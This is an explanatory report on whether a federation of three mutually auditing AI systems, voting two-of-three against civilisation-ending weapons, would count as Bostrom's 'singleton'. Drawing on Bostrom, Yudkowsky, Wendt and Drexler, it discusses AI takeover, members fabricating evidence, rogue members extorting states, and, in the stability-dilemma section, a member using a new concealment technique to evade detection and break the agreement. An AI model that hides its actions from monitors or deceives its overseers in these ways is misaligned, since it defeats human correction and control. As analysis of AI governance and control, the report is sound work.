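# Whether a federation of mutually checking AI systems is still a singleton

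## The definition of a singleton and a model federation

A singleton is a hypothetical world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was using the term by 1998. The term covers a world government, a dominant machine or a universal code of conduct, as long as the result is one agency with no superior or equal. The opposite is a multipolar world, which has several independent agencies at the top, as the present system of sovereign states does.

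A very capable artificial intelligence (AI) system could be used to prevent catastrophes, such as the building of a weapon that could end civilisation. It would need great power, and if there were only one such system, a flaw in it might be fatal to everybody. To make this safer, some people propose building several systems that audit one another and act only jointly under agreed rules. This report calls such an arrangement a federation and its rules the coordinating agreement. Nobody has built one. Supporters hope a federation would avoid the danger of a single all-powerful system, while critics suspect it would be just such a system with more parts. Who is right depends a good deal on what counts as a singleton.

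### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. He says the agency's powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

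The word "among" leaves it slightly unclear whether these powers are a description of what any singleton could do or a test that a candidate must pass. The first reading is more natural. Bostrom does not say what to call an agency that has only one of the two powers. This makes no difference for a world dictatorship, which has both, but it could decide whether a federation with a narrow mandate counts as a singleton.

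Whether an agency is at the "highest level" depends on which other powers are close enough to affect it. On Bostrom's account, the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were close enough to interfere with it.

Some of his examples have an obvious decision-maker. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A friendly superintelligent machine would be one if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. He also includes a "transcending upload", a human mind that is copied into a computer, enhanced to superintelligence, and then dominates the world.

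Two further examples have no ruler, and they stretch the idea of an agency a long way. Suppose that all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values. Those values, together with everyone who held them, would be an agency in Bostrom's broad sense, and therefore a singleton, even if the people involved never met to coordinate.

Bostrom's other case is a self-enforcing moral code that requires its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Such a code might spread to everyone, because once enough agents have adopted it and can detect and punish breaches well enough, the rest do better by joining than by staying out. But Bostrom says the code must be prescriptive enough to produce effectively coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world society. A universal rule against theft would presumably fall short of that. He leaves open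 how much a code has to prescribe to turn its followers into one agency, and a coordinating agreement among AI systems seems to be a code of this sort.

Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain a great variety of independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide its goals. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton yet remain almost undetectable in daily life, acting only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as general security. It might even cultivate diversity within itself to serve its goals. Some singletons would resemble a giant human bureaucracy, with the usual rigidity and urge to expand, but Bostrom warns readers against assuming that all would.

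What holds such different cases together is a capacity. All singletons, he argues, can solve global coordination problems. These are situations in which everyone would do better if all parties held back, yet each party acting alone has reason to go ahead. His list has four entries:

- dangerous arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war;
- a race to colonise space that burns up resources everyone might have shared, an outcome that the economist Robin Hanson modelled for a world without a singleton;
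- extreme inequality, for instance where one state or small group gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm or dispossess the rest;
- evolutionary competition that pushes a population towards a future nobody would have chosen.

A federation that exists to stop civilisation-ending weapons would be working on the first of these problems, but it might have no means of dealing with the other three. Bostrom doesn't say how many such problems an agency must be able to solve to count as a singleton, so the definition also doesn't settle whether a federation with only partial capacity is one.

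Bostrom holds that a singleton could be good, bad or indifferent, though if it went bad, a whole civilisation would go bad with it. He considers it an open question whether life that began on Earth will eventually form one, but thinks it more likely than not. He points to the long historical movement from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. One agency might form a singleton by gaining a decisive lead in a technology such as AI and keeping others from catching up. A singleton might also form by consent, if people came to see that certain problems had no other solution. He observes that both the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars. A federation of protective AI systems would be closer to the route by consent if its builders set it up by agreement.

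### How the term developed

Bostrom's earlier definitions of a singleton pick out different features from the 2005 one. In *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, a mailing-list post of 8 September, Bostrom (1998) defined a singleton as a power that "does not face any external competition" and whose behaviour is constrained only by physical nature and its own standards. He was correcting the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had associated the idea with a general absence of competition. Bostrom replied that a singleton could choose to contain a tooth-and-claw ecology, since the definition excluded only competition from outside.

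By 22 November he was less satisfied, and in another post Bostrom (1998) admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition. He wrote that a singleton could contain many independent minds, so the concept did not imply a unity of mind. It had more to do with global efficiency, which was incompatible with a wasteful race for space. The concept did not specify what goal this efficiency should serve. One possible goal was to leave humans and their successors free to pursue their own goals without coercion.

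According to its footnote, the 2005 note writes up informal remarks that Bostrom published in 2002. These are probably in the appendix to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), which uses the term in an argument about evolution. Digital minds could copy and modify themselves quickly, so competition among them would be fast. Minds that spent resources on "hobbies", Bostrom's word for pursuits that humans value but that bring no competitive return, would lose ground to minds that spent everything on growth. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing the others, but neighbouring societies that did not do this would outgrow it. The protection might work only if there were "only one independent agent" at the highest level of organisation. Bostrom called this agent a singleton and added that it need not be a monolith.

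So the definition's emphasis moved from freedom from outside competition, to efficiency on a global scale, to a single independent agent, and then to a single decision-making agency. A world dictatorship would have all four features, but a federation could be free of outside competition while its members remained independent of one another. This is one reason why people who know the literature well can still disagree about whether a federation is a singleton.

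Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the term into the debate about AI. He asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of its competitors to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", one large enough to dominate the world, and whether it would use that advantage to form a singleton. He kept the wide definition, and even allowed that a singleton might limit itself to upholding certain rules laid down in a treaty.

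Later writers define the word in different ways. *Singleton*, by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues on the discussion site LessWrong, includes the two powers in the definition, so an agency without effective control over its domain would not qualify. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the subject, emphasizes conduct and counts humanity as a singleton if it behaves "roughly like a coherent agent". *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a blog essay, uses the term much more narrowly. In that essay, "the Singleton" is one self-improving AI that has outpaced and crippled its rivals and can then do what it likes with the future.

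If "singleton" means one AI, a federation of several AIs is not a singleton. Bostrom's definition leaves the question open. A world republic can be a singleton under it, so having many parts does not rule a federation out. But several powers do not become one agency just by cooperating on something. The United Nations, whose members have cooperated since 1945, is not a singleton.

### Single points of failure

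The worry about relying on one protective AI system is often about a single point of failure rather than the number of systems. A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone brings down the whole system. If an aircraft has two engines but only one fuel line, the fuel line is a single point of failure because both engines stop if it breaks.

A singleton is defined by who makes the decisions, which makes it different from a single point of failure, a component that the rest of a system depends on. The two are easy to confuse because they share an obvious example. A lone superintelligent machine in charge of the world would be a singleton, and a fault in it could ruin everything.

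A system can have a single point of failure without being a singleton. For example, two rival powers might share the world between them. Neither governs the other, they have no common institutions, and each would be glad to see the other weakened. Both run their missile-warning networks on timing signals from the same satellites, because building a second set was expensive and the first had always worked. If the signal drifts and both networks report an attack that is not happening, both powers fire. One component has then destroyed the whole system, even though there was never a single agency at the highest level.

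It also seems possible for a singleton to have no single point of failure, at least among its ordinary components. A world republic could keep several capitals, duplicate its records and have a line of succession for each office, so that it could lose any one building, official or computer and still carry on as one agency. It is harder to say whether its constitution would count as a component, and so as a single point of failure. The same is true of a federation's coordinating agreement.

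Whether a component is a single point of failure depends on the job being considered. The satellites were a single point of failure for peace between the rival powers, but not for either power's food supply. A component can also fail by giving a wrong output as well as by giving none. A protective system that fails to act lets a weapon through, while one that misjudges may attack people who weren't building a weapon. A safeguard against failing to act, such as a spare system that can act by itself, may not prevent misjudgment and may make it more likely, because either system could then act wrongly.

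### The model federation

The model federation consists of three protective AI systems, A, B and C, each built by a different organisation and running on its own hardware. Each system's standing tasks are to watch the world for civilisation-ending weapons and to audit the other two systems for signs that they are malfunctioning or departing from their purpose.

No member may intervene in the world alone, but any two of the three can authorise an intervention. One faulty member therefore cannot start an intervention, nor can it stop one that the other two authorise. The two-out-of-three rule is a compromise between the risks of rash action and paralysis. Requiring unanimity would give more protection against rash action, but any faulty member could then paralyse the federation.

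The coordinating agreement contains the following terms:

- a list of the forbidden weapons;
- a standard of evidence, which fixes how sure the members must be that someone is building such a weapon before they act;
- an amendment rule, which fixes who can change the agreement and how.

Suppose A finds purchases and laboratory data that point to an engineered pathogen capable of killing most of humanity, and passes the evidence to B and C. B examines it independently and concludes that it meets the standard. C thinks the data fit vaccine research and declines. A and B have the two votes needed, so they shut the laboratory down. C can then audit how A and B reached their judgement, but if it concludes that A fabricated the data, it needs B's agreement before the federation can act against A.

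The model has two variants, which differ only in the interventions they allow. The *blocking federation* can only stop forbidden weapon projects, by closing a site, disabling machinery or destroying a stock of material. It cannot levy a tax, move a border or tell a government how to treat its citizens. The *governing federation* has the same powers, but any two of its members can also tax and allocate territory. Bostrom gives these extra powers as examples of control over major features of a domain. Since the variants have the same membership and voting rule, comparing them shows how much that kind of control matters to whether a federation is a singleton.

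The blocking federation resembles Bostrom's almost invisible machine, the enforcer of background conditions, except that his machine chooses to use little of its supreme power, while the federation's agreement gives it no authority to do more. The size of that difference depends partly on the amendment rule, since a loose rule would let the members vote themselves the powers of a governing federation. The terms above also don't settle whether the members may act against a fourth AI system that might grow strong enough to displace A, B and C without building a weapon on the forbidden list. If they may not, the federation would lack the power to prevent threats to its own supremacy that Bostrom ascribes to a singleton.

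### Agency, dependence and outside correction

People who ask whether such a federation is "really" a singleton often have three different things in mind.

Applying Bostrom's definition requires deciding whether A, B and C form one agency. They might be parts of one decision-maker, as the chambers of a legislature are, or three decision-makers that have struck a bargain. Their separate hardware does not settle this, and neither do their joint decisions, because allied states also make joint decisions and remain separate states.

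*Is there one component whose failure is fatal?* The answer depends on whether all of A, B and C, or any two of them, rely on the same thing, such as a piece of hardware, a method that all the builders used, or a term of the coordinating agreement. It does not depend on whether they amount to one agent. The rival powers with their shared satellites show that separate agents can have such a component.

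*Could anything outside the federation correct it?* If the federation as a whole went wrong, a government, an alliance of states or another AI system might be able to notice and stop it, or nothing might. A full singleton in Bostrom's sense cannot be corrected from outside against its will, because it can prevent any threat to its supremacy. But a federation that nothing outside can correct is not necessarily a single agency. If two rival powers together held all the power in the world, nothing outside the pair could correct it, and there would still be two of them. The people who live under a federation complicate the question. Bostrom allows the inhabitants of a singleton to set its goals, so citizens who can vote down a federation's policy may be part of the agency rather than an outside check on it.

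## The case that the federation is a singleton

The most direct way to argue that the federation is a singleton is to compare it with each clause of Bostrom's definition, and then with the two powers he ascribes to a singleton. The governing federation meets every clause, while the blocking federation meets most of them. Whether it meets the rest depends on what counts as the "ability" to prevent threats or control a domain.

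### The definition applied to the two variants

| Part of the definition | Governing federation | Blocking federation |
|---|---|---|
| A world order | Yes, since it can act anywhere | Yes, since it can act anywhere |
| A single decision-making agency | Two votes out of three settle every joint act | Two votes out of three settle every joint act, but only on weapons |
| At the highest level | No state can overrule it on weapons, taxes or borders | No state can overrule it on weapons |
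| Prevents threats to its existence and supremacy | Yes | Yes, if the members may act against a rival AI |
| Controls major features of its domain | Yes | One feature only: which weapons exist |

These verdicts assume that the members are powerful enough for their task. If a large state could successfully bar the federation from its laboratories, neither variant would be at the highest level.

The governing federation's powers give its members some ability to address all four coordination problems on Bostrom's list. They can ban the weapons behind an arms race and divide claims in space before anyone races for them. They can also tax a state that has pulled dangerously far ahead, or a population whose growth would crowd out everyone else.

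The governing federation can also defend itself. If A goes wrong, B and C have the votes to act against it. If a fourth AI system begins to catch up, two members can tax its electricity or reassign the land under its data centres. But if A and B go wrong together, they can outvote C, and whatever they decide within the agreement is the federation's decision. The federation is then unsafe to rely on, but it is still one agency, just as a government with a corrupt majority is still one government.

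The blocking federation is a harder case because its terms don't specify whether the members may act against a fourth AI system. A sensible drafter would probably let them, since a system strong enough to displace A, B and C could build any weapon on the list. One can also argue from Bostrom's wording that the federation is a singleton. He writes about ability rather than permission, and members that can shut down any site on Earth can shut down the one where a rival runs.

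But that argument would also give the blocking federation every power of the governing one, because members that can shut any site on Earth can also threaten a government with closures until it pays them a tax or gives up a province. If ability means physical capacity, the difference between the variants disappears. It seems better to say that an agency is able to do only what it can do through its own procedure. Suppose A and B voted to tax France. Their vote would have no force under the blocking agreement, so they would be two rogue systems extorting money with a capacity that they had as members but the federation did not have.

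Read this way, the blocking federation can prevent threats to its supremacy if its drafters gave it authority to act against rivals, but it has only part of the power of control, because it decides which weapons exist and leaves taxes and borders to states. It may still be at the highest level, because it prevails when its mandate conflicts with a government's. If a government insists that a building is a vaccine plant and two members conclude that it is a weapons site, the building closes, so in practice the members decide where their own authority ends.

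### Whether both powers are necessary

Bostrom seems to be describing singletons, rather than setting a test for them, when he lists their two powers. He introduces the list with "among", and his examples also support this reading. For instance, his condition for a friendly superintelligent machine mentions only threats and obstruction by others, not taxation or territory. If an agency did need both powers in full, the blocking federation would not be a singleton.

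The moral code is even harder to reconcile with a strict test. A code that everyone follows has no treasury and draws no borders. Its followers might set up a treasury and draw borders if the code required it, but Bostrom asks only that the code produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society. He describes the "essential property" of all singletons as the ability to solve global coordination problems, without mentioning either power.

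But Bostrom presumably chose those two powers because an agency without them would struggle to solve the problems he cared about. A body that can't tax or allocate anything will not do much about extreme inequality or a race for space. Alex_Altair and colleagues, whose stricter definition requires both powers, may have read him this way. Even so, they say that a singleton need not micromanage its domain and could allow diverse forms of organisation within it. The governing federation is therefore a singleton under either definition. The blocking federation is a singleton under the looser one, if stopping civilisation-ending weapons is enough coordination.

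### Yudkowsky on groups and individuals

Yudkowsky (2004) argued in *Re: One or more AIs??* that the feeling that separate machines cannot be a single thing is a poor guide to AI. Someone may accept all of the above and still have that feeling about three machines on three sets of hardware. The piece is a mailing-list post of 30 May, and most of it is a letter he had written a year earlier to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology.

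He was answering a correspondent, Mark Waser, who had described a system much like the model federation. In Waser's scenario, an AI that is friendly to humanity tests an improvement to its own goals, finds nothing wrong and adopts it. Circumstances then change unexpectedly, and the improvement turns out to be catastrophic. Three other friendly AIs, which never adopted it, see the danger and outvote the first, which undoes the improvement. Waser thought that good engineering and human history both favoured such an arrangement.

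In his letter, Yudkowsky attributes the sharp line between groups and individuals to two facts about humans. Human minds cannot merge, whereas AIs might, a difference he illustrates with messengers who can pool their organs. Human goals are also full of references to the person who has them. Two equally hungry people have different goals because each wants the food for himself, whereas two AIs that want as many paperclips as possible share a goal, and neither need care which of them makes the paperclips.

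Yudkowsky's main example has two AIs, one that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staples. They are about equally strong, so both would lose a lot in a war, and they agree to divide the solar system instead. Neither has any reason to leave humans a share, and both get more by also dividing whatever humans are using. Yudkowsky wrote that, from a human point of view, the result might not look very different from a single AI that wanted both paperclips and staples.

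An invented example shows how close the resemblance can be. Let the solar system hold 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 and give each AI an even chance of taking the other 80, so each expects 40 from fighting. Both prefer any split that gives each more than 40, and two equal bargainers would presumably settle on 50 each. Now imagine a single AI that divides the 100 units to maximize (*p* − 40) × (*s* − 40), where *p* goes to paperclips, *s* goes to staples, and neither may fall below 40. (Economists often use a product of this kind, proposed by John Nash, to model bargaining.) The single AI also chooses 50 and 50, which gives 10 × 10 = 100, while 55 and 45 would give only 15 × 5 = 75. An observer could not tell from the amounts of paperclips and staples produced whether one AI or two were at work.

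Yudkowsky then asks whether humans could bargain better with two AIs than with one. Suppose humans somehow gained a serious threat against both and used it to demand treatment as near-equals. He sees no reason why the same threat would not work on a single AI that wanted both paperclips and staples. He grants that dividing power among many humans may lead to fairer results, but he thinks this works by drawing out a sense of fairness that people already have, so it would not work on an AI without one. He concludes that getting AIs to treat humans well is much the same problem whether there are a thousand of them or one.

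Two bargaining AIs behave like one agent only while their bargain holds. In the invented example, suppose the staple AI grows stronger, so that it now expects 50 from a war and the paperclip AI expects only 30. If they can reopen their bargain, the same reasoning gives a new split of 60 for staples and 40 for paperclips. The single AI has a fixed formula, so it stays at 50 and 50.

The equivalence also works in the other direction, as Waser had already argued in the message Yudkowsky was answering. He said that one AI with enough internal partitioning should count as several AIs, and that one with too little partitioning needed more. If nothing separates a well-partitioned individual from a close-knit group, calling the federation "one" is no more justified than calling it "three". Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows only that having parts is no reason to deny that the federation is a singleton.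 Yudkowsky was also writing about how humans would fare, not about Bostrom's definition. The positive case has to rest on how firmly the members' agreement holds them together.

### The stability dilemma

An argument from the strength of the agreement runs as follows.

1. Either the coordinating agreement reliably binds A, B and C or it does not. It reliably binds them if each will keep to it even when a breach is tempting, or if the others can stop any breach.
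2. If it reliably binds them, one procedure, the two-out-of-three vote, settles how they jointly use their power, and no member can act against the result.
3. If one procedure settles how the most powerful systems in the world act, and nothing stands above it, there is a single decision-making agency at the highest level.
4. If the agreement does not reliably bind them, each member can act alone whenever the gain is large enough. There are then three agencies at the highest level, and the peace between them is a truce.
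5. So the federation is either a singleton or a truce in a multipolar world.

This argument is awkward for anyone who supports a federation because they fear a singleton. They want an arrangement in which no member can intervene alone. But the more dependable that arrangement is, the more clearly the federation counts as a singleton, and avoiding that result means making the agreement easier to break.

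The third step is the most open to attack, because something can bind reliably without being an agency. If a lock on their missiles made it impossible for three powers to fire at one another, it would bind them perfectly but wouldn't decide anything. Each power would still run its own affairs, and they would have no common way of responding to something new, such as a plague or an asteroid. Bostrom's condition on moral codes draws the same distinction.

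The model federation's agreement does more than forbid things, though. It also includes a way to decide new cases that its drafters never saw. When A brings evidence of an engineered pathogen, the members have to judge the evidence, vote and act, and C has to accept the result. It is reasonable to call that making a decision. The third step fails for agreements that only forbid things, but it looks sound for one that sets up a binding vote.

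The dilemma could also fail if a member could be in some stable condition between being bound and being free. One candidate is a self-enforcing agreement, which each member keeps because it expects the others to keep it and to punish breaches. Suppose that member A would gain 10 units of whatever it values from a breach, that the others have a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, and that A would lose 30 units if punished. The expected loss is 15, so A keeps the agreement. If a new technique for hiding its activities cuts the chance of detection to 20 per cent, the expected loss falls to 6, and A does better to break the agreement even though its terms have not changed.

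Bostrom allows that incentives of this sort can hold a singleton together, because the moral code he describes works through them. He also allowed for unification by treaty in his 2014 book. A self-enforcing agreement can therefore count as binding while the incentives last. But "reliably" then covers a range, and nobody has said how likely a breach must be before the arrangement is a truce rather than a singleton. An agreement that holds in 99 years out of 100 could reasonably be called either.

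A more promising middle ground is an agreement that binds its members on some subjects and leaves them free on others, as the blocking agreement does. The dilemma then applies to each subject separately, and the answer is "singleton" for weapons and "multipolar" for taxes. This arrangement might be stable, but it could also fail. Suppose A and C quarrel over computer chips, which the agreement does not cover. A wins, buys far more hardware and becomes so strong that B and C can no longer punish it. A's promise not to intervene alone is now less reliable, even though the quarrel was not about weapons. To prevent this, the members would have to extend the agreement to chips, and then perhaps to whatever else affects their relative strength.

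### Wendt's world state

Political theorists have long disagreed about whether such halfway arrangements can last among states. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) argues that they cannot, and that the system of states will eventually become a single world state. He guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years, though his argument doesn't depend on that estimate. His account is relevant to the federation because it describes how loosely organised a world state could be and explains why an alliance of independent powers would not be a stable substitute.

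He takes his definition from the sociologist Max Weber. A state is an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence within a society. Wendt separates four elements:

- a monopoly of force, so that those who control organised violence cannot decide on its use independently of one another and always operate as a "team";
- legitimacy, meaning that the people subject to this power regard it as right;
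- sovereignty, the exclusive right to enforce the law;
- corporate agency, the capacity of the members to act consistently as a single agent.

Wendt's monopoly of force requires much less than central command. In a footnote, he adds that the team might have no single head, as in a federal or democratic system. A world state could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its parts. It could subcontract enforcement to national armies, perhaps on the pattern of NATO, instead of having one world army. It would need some way of making binding choices, but not a government with one leader whose word was final.

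He accepts separate armies only if some structure "can command and enforce a collective response to threats" and the states have given up the right to decide for themselves whether to cooperate. Any number of separate bodies can therefore carry out enforcement, but a common structure must authorise it. The model federation fits these conditions well. A, B and C resemble national armies, since each has its own hardware and its own builder. The two-out-of-three rule makes them a team, since none may decide alone to use force.

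The federation fits the other elements less well. The blocking federation has no monopoly of force, because states keep their armies and can fight ordinary wars without asking anyone. Neither variant is legitimate in Wendt's sense unless the people under it come to accept it. Corporate agency is also doubtful, because Wendt thinks a stable collective agent needs a shared identity to which its members will subordinate their private judgement, and a federation of auditors depends on members keeping theirs. The two may conflict less than they seem to, since C can accept losing the vote, as an outvoted minister does, and still believe that the laboratory was making vaccines.

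The federation can be a singleton without being a world state. Bostrom treats world government as only one of many types of singleton, and his examples include a dictatorship, which nobody need regard as legitimate. Wendt's account also supports the singleton case, because his idea of political unity is much more demanding than that of a singleton and still allows separate forces under a common decision.

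Wendt's argument about stability concerns collective security, an arrangement in which states promise to defend one another but keep their sovereignty. He finds two weaknesses in it. A state can withdraw and arm itself for aggression, and the others have no right to prevent this. Each state also keeps the right to stop treating outsiders as having any rights, so outsiders depend on its goodwill. He thinks that people and states want recognition, meaning that others accept them as subjects with their own rights, and that they will keep struggling for it until some authority can enforce it.

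The weakness about withdrawal applies directly to a federation. The model agreement has no term on leaving. If C may leave, keep its hardware and grow as strong as it likes, the federation is a collective security pact and has the same problem. If A and B may stop C from leaving, the members have given up something very close to sovereignty. The argument about recognition applies much less well. Wendt bases it on human psychology and the behaviour of human groups, and A, B and C have no obvious reason to care whether the others recognise them. Without that motive, his account gives no reason to expect an unstable federation to move towards closer union rather than fall apart.

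A federation that fell apart would still fit the dilemma, which rules out only a lasting middle ground. But Wendt's critics dispute even this in the case of states. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, denies that a world state is inevitable, citing human agency. Another response, the P2P Foundation's *Panarchy Is What We Make Of It*, proposes that the stable end point is a global governance network with no world state. Wendt (2015) was still defending inevitability in a talk at Hiram College twelve years after his article. The world has not reached any of these end points, so history cannot settle who is right. The claim that there is no stable middle ground is plausible for a federation whose members can shift in strength, but nobody has shown that it is true in general.

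### Whether the concept is too broad

If a singleton can be a dictatorship, a republic, a machine or a moral code, anything orderly enough may seem to qualify. Calling the federation a singleton would then be true but uninformative.

The range of examples is less of a problem than it looks, because "singleton" still excludes many arrangements. "Solvent" similarly applies to banks, bakers and pensioners, but not to anyone who cannot pay their debts. The present world of sovereign states is not a singleton, and it also fails Pablo's test of behaving roughly like a coherent agent. A moral code that only forbids things would not qualify either, nor would three AI systems that left one another alone out of fear.

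Bostrom groups such different things under one heading because he thinks that an intelligent species able to solve global coordination problems may develop very differently, over the long run, from one that cannot. If he is right, the distinction is useful even though singletons vary so much.

The objection has some force in borderline cases, since Bostrom sets no threshold of coordination and the blocking federation is close to any plausible one. One person could call it a singleton with a narrow mandate and another could call it a powerful police force in a multipolar world, even if they agreed about everything it would do. The choice of words matters more for the governing federation, whose members can tax everyone, redraw any border and disarm any rival. Anyone who denied that it was a singleton would have to explain what more a singleton could do.

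## The case that the federation is not a singleton

The case against calling the federation a singleton starts from the word "agency" in Bostrom's definition. On a structural reading, a world order has a single decision-making agency only if one body can direct all of it. No body in the federation can do this, because A cannot give orders to B or C, and nobody has authority over all three.

Two members voting together are not such a body, even though their vote settles what the federation does, because the agreement lets them authorise an intervention but not command the third member. If A and B vote to close the suspect laboratory, C need not send a machine or lend any hardware. A parliament also works through shifting majorities, but it has a treasury and a civil service to carry out its laws whichever majority passed them. The blocking federation has neither, so its strength depends on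 what the members of each majority contribute.

### Stopping and steering

The power to stop is the ability to prevent or halt an action, while the power to steer is the ability to choose an outcome and direct other people's efforts towards it. A health inspector can stop a restaurant by closing it, but the owner steers it by choosing the menu, the prices and the staff. The blocking federation is in the inspector's position, because it can close a weapons site but cannot decide what anybody does with the building afterwards.

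John C. Calhoun, a nineteenth-century American politician and defender of slavery, built a theory of government on this difference. *The Philadelphian system* (Deudney 1995) quotes him on it. Calhoun held that a constitutional government needs both the negative power of "preventing or arresting action", which makes the constitution, and the positive power of acting, which makes the government. In his terms, a federation that can only block action is a constitution without a government.

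Suppose a laboratory could pursue any of ten projects, two of which are on the forbidden list. The blocking federation prevents those two. The owners can choose any of the other eight, such as making vaccines or studying crop diseases, or they can sell the laboratory and retire. The federation cannot enforce a preference among these options.

However, blocking enough projects also determines which ones go ahead. If two members could add anything to the list of prohibitions, they could forbid nine of the ten projects and leave the owners with only one option. The distinction between stopping and steering therefore holds only while the list is short and the amendment rule is strict.

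The structural case is much weaker for the governing federation, which can steer from the start by taxing people and allocating territory. Defenders of the structural reading can still point out that no two members can command the third, but ministers in a coalition government often can't command one another either, and the coalition still governs. The arguments below mostly concern the blocking federation.

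### Capability without one mind

Eric Drexler, the recipient of Yudkowsky's letter, later published the opposite view. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk in London, Drexler (2018) objected to picturing advanced AI as "The AI", a single mind that decides what the future looks like. He pointed out that AI systems come out of research and development and perform tasks with bounded time and resources. AI can take over research task by task, so the technology could improve faster and faster without any one system improving itself.

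Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that can together do almost any task, including building new systems. Some of them, such as self-driving cars, would be agents, but they would be products with limited jobs. Others would not be agents at all. His example is a translation system that knows more chemistry, history and psychology than any human. It could be superintelligent without having any goals, and its job would end once it had translated the text it was given.

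Drexler's technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which shares the talk's title, disputes the idea that a system made of rational agents must itself be one agent. Drexler found this assumption widespread in informal discussions of AI safety and thought the case for it "extraordinarily weak". The assumption's mathematical background is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions must choose as though it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes.

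Drexler replies that the conditions are very easy to meet. A system that never does anything meets them, and so does one that acts only once, since it has no chance to be inconsistent. A highly intelligent system can also meet them while caring only about a small task that ends soon. And even if each part of a system has a utility function, it doesn't follow that the whole has one. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and game theory shows that rational agents can end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another possible one.

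An invented example shows how this could happen between two members, A and B. Each has spare computing power, which it can spend on watching for weapons or on guarding against the other. If both watch, each gets 6 units of whatever it values. If one guards while the other watches, the guard gets 8 and the watcher gets 1. If both guard, each gets 3. A does better by guarding whatever B does (8 rather than 6 if B watches, 3 rather than 1 if B guards), and the same is true of B. So both guard and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both watched.

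A single agent in charge of both machines would have chosen to watch. Here, unlike in Yudkowsky's example of paperclips and staples, an observer could tell from the outcome that there were two AIs. But coordinating agreements are partly meant to prevent such waste, so a good agreement would remove some of the evidence that the members are separate.

Drexler also argues that someone dealing with several agents can choose which one to talk to, and can take a complaint about one of them to its competitor. This argument applies even if the members cooperate. Treating the group as a single entity ignores this choice. If a government thinks A has fabricated evidence against its laboratory, it can put its case to B before the vote. With Yudkowsky's single AI, nobody could appeal to the staples half against the paperclips half.

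Drexler also grants that people could combine services into a unitary agent, and that one might emerge without anybody intending it. The bigger difficulty is that A, B and C are not much like his services. A translation service finishes each job, but these three systems watch the whole world for weapons permanently and can intervene anywhere, which makes them closer to the powerful agents that he wants people to stop assuming.

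Drexler's later online essay *The Open Agency Model* (2023) suggests a different way to build the members. It divides an ambitious task into roles. Some models propose plans, and others criticise and compare them. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and deadlines, while independent monitors report on the results. The roles are not defined by ability, so a very capable model could fill any of them. *Role Architectures*, a follow-up, adds that each system should perform episodic tasks with fixed inputs and a fixed range of possible actions.

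In the pathogen case, one model might draft five responses to the evidence, ranging from an inspection to a full closure. Others would check the drafts for mistakes, and somebody would choose one. A separate system would then carry out the chosen response and have no further task. No system would have the goal, the plan and the means to act all at once, so the federation would be about as far from a single directing mind as an effective organisation can get.

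Readers of the essay doubted whether this could work against a determined opponent. One thought that the federation would decide too slowly to defeat a hostile AI, and that parts which each mostly behaved well might still push together for a larger budget. Another replied that AI evaluators could replace the humans in the loop, so the process could run in real time. But that would also remove the people who were supposed to steer the federation. If it doesn't wait for humans, it proposes, judges and acts by itself, which makes it look more like one agent.

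### What makes several systems several

Arguing from the number of members requires a way to count them, and Critch and Krueger (2020) propose one, called operational separation, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They count AI systems as multiple when the systems run on physically or virtually separated units of computing hardware, and each unit has fast, rich connections among its own sensors, processors and actuators but comparatively narrow connections to the other units.

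Suppose A collects 1,000 terabytes of evidence about the laboratory but can send B only 1 terabyte before the vote is due. B has to decide which samples to ask for, gather some evidence of its own and reach a judgement from different information, so its point of view is not just a copy of A's.

Critch and Krueger resist treating such a collection as one agent. They see the appeal of having fewer concepts to handle, but argue that this approach hides two practical problems: how much autonomy each unit should have and how to divide responsibilities among the units. The mathematical model they recommend, a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, makes these problems explicit. In it, several decision-makers serve a common purpose, but each must act on only its own observations. Perfect agreement about goals would therefore not turn A, B and C into one system.

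This is good evidence that the federation contains three AI systems, but rather poor evidence that it contains three agencies at the highest level. The ministries of a single government also have many internal connections and few external ones. Critch and Krueger offer the definition as a rough one for their own purposes, and they accept that it may sometimes help to view the same collection both as one system and as several. Under their test, a fast connection to A's internal workings would also make B less separate from A, even though it would let B audit A more thoroughly.

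Waser claims that one AI with enough partitioning should count as several. He wanted to stop a bad change to one part from bringing down the rest, so another possible test is whether the partitioning is enough to contain a failure. The two tests can produce different results. Three data centres joined only by a narrow link are operationally separate, but if they all install the same small update every night, a flaw in it reaches all three by morning. By Waser's standard, they would presumably need more partitioning to count as several.

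Yudkowsky thought that partitions could make things worse. In his example of the messengers, a runner delivers a message only if several organs all hold out. Suppose there are three, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing. One runner then gets through 73 per cent of the time, and at least one of two separate runners gets through about 93 per cent of the time. If the two runners could merge, so that each organ had a backup, the message would be lost only if both copies of the same organ failed, and it would arrive 97 per cent of the time.

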